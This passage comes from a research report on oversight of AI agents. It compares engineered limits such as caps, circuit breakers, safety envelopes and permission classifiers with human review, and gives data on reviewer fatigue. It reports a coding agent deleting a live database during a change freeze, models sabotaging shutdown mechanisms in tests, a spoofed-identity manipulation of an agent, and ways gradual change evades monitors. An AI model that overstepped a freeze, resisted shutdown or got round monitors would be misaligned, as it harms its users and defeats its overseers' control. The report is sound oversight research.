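With the queue, the exchange closes Ann's larger account, then takes the last $10,000 from Bob, and never reaches her smaller one. With the common level, splitting leaves her worse off, because her larger account now has a leverage of 9 and the spare equity in the smaller one no longer lowers it.

The proof works the same way. An account above *t* must close its excess, and an account below *t* can't lend its spare room to another. At any given *t*, splitting therefore never reduces the amount Ann has to close, and may increase it. If that amount increases, the exchange reaches its total at a higher *t*, where Bob closes less and Ann has to close more. The rule can even reward traders for merging their accounts.

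The theorem is about sharing out losses from bets on a single asset, but the definition also applies to caps on activity. A rule for allowances resists splitting if an actor's identities together never get more than a single identity would. A flat cap fails this test because *N* accounts get *N* times the cap. An allowance proportional to a deposit passes because the total depends only on the amount deposited. If every $10 deposited allows one request a minute, $1,000 allows 100 requests a minute, whether it is in one account or split evenly across a hundred.

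Both rules depend on something that splitting can't increase, such as equity or a deposit. Douceur's first result is similar, because the number of laptops a server can impersonate is proportional to its computing power. Without an authority to identify people, a service can stop actors from gaining by splitting only if it lets an actor with a hundred times the money do a hundred times as much.

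## Whether engineered limits could replace human pace

Across the seven cases, engineered limits restrict different things, and most of them still leave part of the work to people.

| Limit | What it restricts | What sets it off | Who or what acts during the pause | Does splitting defeat it? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | Trading in all stocks | A large fall in a share index | Traders change their orders, and exchange staff confer | No, because the index reflects everyone's trades | Weak: few halts, and no comparable days without one |
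| Price bands | How far one stock's price moves in a few minutes | A price stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | Traders and their programs, then an auction | Not with extra accounts, but selling can move to related funds | Fair: one study compared stocks with and without an early version |
| IEX delay | How soon an order takes effect | Nothing, because every order waits | IEX's computers update prices | No | Fair for the exchange as a whole, weak for the delay alone |
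| Payment and trading caps | The value that moves | A payment or total above the cap | Staff, if the system refers the payment to them | Yes, unless one cap covers all accounts | Case histories, mainly Knight and Ronin |
| Virus throttle | Connections to new addresses | More than one new address a second | Software blocks the machine, and administrators repair it | Partly, because each infected machine has its own cap | Good on single machines, thin on networks |
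| Staged release | The share of users who get a change | A canary that does worse than the control group | Software restores the old version, and engineers investigate | Not with extra accounts, but some changes skip the stages | Good, though mostly from companies' reports on themselves |
| AI agent limits | Tokens, steps, requests or trades | An empty bucket, a spent budget or a sharp price fall | Usually nobody | Yes, unless the agents share a cap | Simulations, and one trial without real money |

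The most successful limits gained time for a useful response that was already prepared. IEX reprices its pegged orders during the delay. Gandalf, Microsoft's monitoring system, stops a bad update before most machines receive it. In 2024, Ronin's staff paused the bridge 38 minutes after the first withdrawal. These limits also measured something close to the harm and covered the route by which it would spread. Knight Capital's $2 million limit measured the right thing but wasn't connected to the router, and CrowdStrike's staged rollout didn't cover the files that crashed its customers' computers.

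Engineered limits differ in how much they need people. Nobody has to think during IEX's delay, because its designers decided in advance what an out-of-date price was and what to do about it. A failed canary release is nearly as simple, since going back to the old version is usually safe. But in a stock market crash nobody knows beforehand whether the fall is a panic, and a bank employee who phones a customer about a suspicious transfer may learn something that no rule anticipated. Software has replaced people most completely where designers could specify both the fault and the remedy in advance, which is hard to do for an AI agent that does many kinds of work.

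### The case for limits

Supporters of engineered limits want people to make fewer decisions and take longer over them. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, begins by explaining that companies use machine learning because it is faster and cheaper than people, so having a person approve each decision removes much of the benefit. But machine learning systems fail in ways that need human attention. Opponents can fool them with specially designed inputs, and the systems may carry on as before when circumstances have changed.

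A *safety envelope* is a set of bounds within which a system can act freely. For self-driving cars, researchers have designed an envelope that provably prevents collisions if every car stays within it. Each car must stay far enough behind the one in front to stop in time, even if that car brakes as hard as physically possible. If both cars travel at 30 metres a second and brake equally hard, the gap has to cover only the distance the rear car travels before it starts braking. That is 30 metres for a driver who takes a second to react, and 3 metres for software that takes a tenth of a second.

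The proof works because engineers understand how cars brake. Nobody has such a reliable model of a stock market, so Manheim regards market circuit breakers as rules of thumb that give much weaker assurance.

Manheim proposes a compromise, the *dynamic safety envelope*, in which software monitors the situation and people adjust the bounds at their own speed. His example is a program that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda and learns from live data. An opponent could run propaganda accounts designed to teach the program to ban innocent people. To guard against this, a monitor would look for sudden changes in how the propaganda accounts behave. If it found one, the program would stop, or leave the new data out of its training, until someone had reviewed it. The envelope might also require human review before the program could suspend certain kinds of account.

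Manheim called this a stop-gap and knew of no existing system like it. The approach also depends on the monitor detecting the change, and a patient opponent might change the accounts' behaviour too gradually to trigger it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* has a similar rule, which lets security software take pre-authorised, reversible actions at full speed. The paper calls the set of permitted actions an *action envelope*. People can veto these actions as they happen, and they audit a sample afterwards. The software's freedom depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether people could undo it, whether there is time for review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an adversary could manipulate the inputs.

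| Action | Most freedom allowed |
|---|---|
| Sorting and ranking security alerts | Full autonomy |
| Blocking a suspicious source, if the block expires automatically | Freedom within an envelope |
| Adding generated code that controls who can log in | A person approves each change |
| Changing the envelope itself | People decide |

The paper cites a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. The company behind the agent responded by separating test data from live data, improving rollback and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. All three changed the system itself, whereas the freeze had only been an instruction.

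An envelope lets people decide earlier, when they have time to think. A manager can spend an afternoon deciding whether an agent may block network addresses, but nobody can spend that long on each of 2,000 requests. The paper predicts that when there are many actions, auditing a sample will catch more errors than asking people to approve every action. Nobody has tested this directly.

### What limits leave out

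A cap on the number of actions limits harmful and harmless actions alike. A trigger meant to detect harm works only if someone has foreseen that kind of harm. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, make this objection to automatic kill switches, because agents often work in situations that nobody specified in advance. They add that a rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has done something irreversible.

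Even a stop that comes in time can do damage. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares agents with chemical plants, where an abrupt shutdown can release the heat and pressure that the running process kept under control, so operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. An agent may likewise have scheduled tasks and sent instructions to other systems before it stops, and someone then has to deal with each of them.

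Perez also describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step justifies a halt. Software can detect some of this drift. He cites a study in which a simple monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps before they occurred. The objection is therefore weaker against monitors that look for patterns than against simple counts. But someone still has to decide what counts as a violation, and an automatic check can't detect that its own specification is wrong.

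Limits also don't help anyone understand the work. A clerk who has paid a firm's invoices for a year knows its suppliers, but after a year of an agent paying them within its caps, the firm may have nobody who does. Richardson (2026), in *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns*, calls the software version of this problem "cognitive debt", the gap between what a program does and what its team knows about it. He advises teams to let agents write routine connecting code quickly but slow them down on the program's core. For example, a team could require that a member understand each change to the core before it takes effect. This rule would keep human pace where he thinks it matters most. His advice is a consultant's opinion, and he offers no measurements.

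The loss of practice matters most when something goes wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that the more reliable the automation is, the less often people have to take over, and the less prepared they are when they do.

Engineered limits are easier to raise than human ones. Nobody can decide to read ten times as fast, but the owner of an agent can change its cap in a settings file. US exchanges need the SEC's approval to loosen the thresholds for their trading halts, whereas most owners of AI agents can raise their limits without anyone's approval and profit from the extra speed.

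Users already loosen restrictions in this way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had, by June 2026, written a rule that let Claude Code run some commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

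*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that only a named owner, independent of the team that builds or runs the models, be allowed to change an envelope, and that each change be recorded under that person's name. Manheim suggests that a regulator or an industry consortium could set the bounds. Outsiders have less to gain from raising a limit, but they also know less about the work and may set it badly.

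### How well people review AI output

People who argue against limits assume that human reviewers exercise judgement, which limits lack. Recent measurements suggest that reviewers often fail to exercise it when they have too much to review.

In June 2025, a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. It measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

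| | Before the increase | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

Output per developer doubled, but in their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute only a 46% increase to AI use. Even that figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

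Careful review didn't keep up with the increase in pull requests. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 afterwards. Those that received a written comment from a person rose from 39 to about 65, while those that didn't rose from 61 to about 245. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the company no longer waited for reviewers.

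The reduced human review did no obvious damage. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human review may have been catching few serious faults, or AI review may have caught them instead. But He and colleagues warn that these measures do not capture outages, undiscovered defects or code that is hard to maintain.

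*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports more mixed results across 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappears after weighting by contributor. The clearest drop was among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", whose review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to under 30%.

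Reviewers also seem to become less critical with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code in public projects. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they didn't measure whether the agents' code improved. If it did, approving more of it would have been reasonable.

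### Approving an agent's commands

People who directly supervise agents approve nearly every request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of requests to run a command. That could be reasonable, since most commands are harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software workers, cautions that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

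In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous requests that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This decline fits a hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that developers look less closely as requests accumulate.

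Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier that examines each command, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, regardless of session length. The company published these results in support of making the check the default in its product, and the testers were working in a practice environment with none of their own projects at risk. Even so, the difference is large, since the testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11%. An agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many such commands under the classifier before more got past it than past the testers.

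The figures also allow a rough test of the prediction that auditing a sample works better than approving everything. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and a team has time to examine a random 100 of them carefully and catches 90% of the harmful actions in that sample. The team would find about 9% of all harmful actions, which is better than Anthropic's testers did after 50 requests but worse than they did at the start. The audit also happens after the agent has acted, so it helps only if the team can still undo the damage. A team that concentrated on the riskiest actions should do better.

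The information in a request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the request didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

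People review better when they have more to decide. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. These rejections show that people are willing to disagree at the planning stage, though they don't prove that anyone read the plans well. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends that agents confirm a task's goal and scope before they start. A person might spend five minutes on a plan and then let the agent work within it for hours.

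Anthropic's classifier replaces some human judgement, which a token bucket can't do. But a model that checks another model may share its blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the first model's own flaws by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. Suppose 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous and the checker misses 10% of planted dangerous commands. If it also misses 10% of the agent's own, 0.1% of all commands are dangerous and get through. If it misses 30% of the agent's own, the ratio is 3, and 0.3% get through.

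### Limits that hand control back to people

A middle position is to let agents work freely until they reach a limit, then bring in a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two versions already in use. Some coding agents can do anything inside a closed-off part of the computer but need permission to act outside it. Microsoft's Agent Framework lets an agent ask for help when its confidence is low. The second version works only if the agent's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong.

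Claude Code's automatic check also returns control to the user, who has to approve actions by hand again if it blocks three in a row or 20 in a session. The trading agent AllPath had a similar trigger for large losses, but it never fired. Neither example shows that people make good decisions after a limit trips. Claude Code's users may do better than Anthropic's testers because they face fewer requests, or they may do worse because they have been doing something else.

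An automated system that stops for human review needs enough reviewers. Suppose a company runs 500 agents, each agent trips a limit twice a day, and each review takes six minutes. The reviews take 100 hours a day, which is enough work for 13 people. But agents often trip limits together because the same outage or price fall affects them all. If 200 stop within a few minutes, the 13 reviewers need about an hour and a half to clear them. The company then has to keep the agents waiting, hire enough reviewers for the busiest hour, or let reviewers rush and lose the judgement it hired them for.

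*Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets out the conditions reviewers need to work well. They should be able to do the task without the machine, and practise regularly to keep that ability. They should record their own judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, because otherwise they tend to adopt its assumptions. The company should plant faults and measure how many the reviewers catch. A reviewer who never overrules a machine known to make mistakes probably isn't checking. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and looking more closely at long runs of approvals.

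Refusing a single action may not be enough. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent kept trying other approaches, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. A limit that hands control back to a person should therefore pause the whole task until someone has looked at it.

### Who has the authority to stop a system

The law doesn't yet ensure that someone will be ready when a limit trips. The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee and interrupt them. These rules take effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, and many agents may not count as high-risk. Organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to competent people and suspend a system when certain risks arise. But Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear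 duty for these organisations to implement the supplier's oversight measures, so a company could buy an agent with a well-designed limit and never set the limit up properly.

Perez asks four questions about any stop: what can technically be halted, who may halt it, what evidence justifies doing so, and whose knowledge counts. All four are hard to answer for agents. The developer, the business using the agent and the company hosting it may each be able to stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it. The person who sees the danger may have no authority to act, and whoever has that authority may profit from letting the agent continue.

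Perez had two language models independently classify some 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. In about 80% of the 1,213 he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. The main gap was clear legal authority for harms such as fraud and deepfakes, and the technical ability to stop the system for physical harms and AI agents. These findings are models' judgements about reported incidents, so they don't show how often stops fail in general. Perez also surveyed 40 laws and other governance documents and found binding requirements for stopping AI in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could restart. By contrast, the US rule for market-wide trading halts sets the threshold, the length of the halt and how trading resumes.

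A stop can also be too broad. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages until 1 July.

Agents also need a reliable way to tell who is giving an order. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrator privileges because a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's. In other tests, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so they could finish a task. Those tests were artificial, and nobody knows how often such resistance happens in ordinary use. But the results support Perez's view that a stop should rely on controls the agent can't change, such as someone else's power to revoke its passwords.

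Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each point where stopping it is possible. Governments would also have emergency powers over the companies that host agents, and regulators would have access to the evidence they need. California's refinery rules offer a useful model for authority inside a company, because they give the person who notices a danger a formal route to someone who can act. Any employee may recommend shutting down a unit because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge may order it.

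But people don't always use the authority they have. Pilots are required to abandon a landing if their approach is unstable, yet Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3% of the time. If an agent pauses automatically and stays paused until someone restarts it, no one has to decide under pressure to stop it. Someone still has to decide when to restart it, though, and may approve that request as readily as any other.
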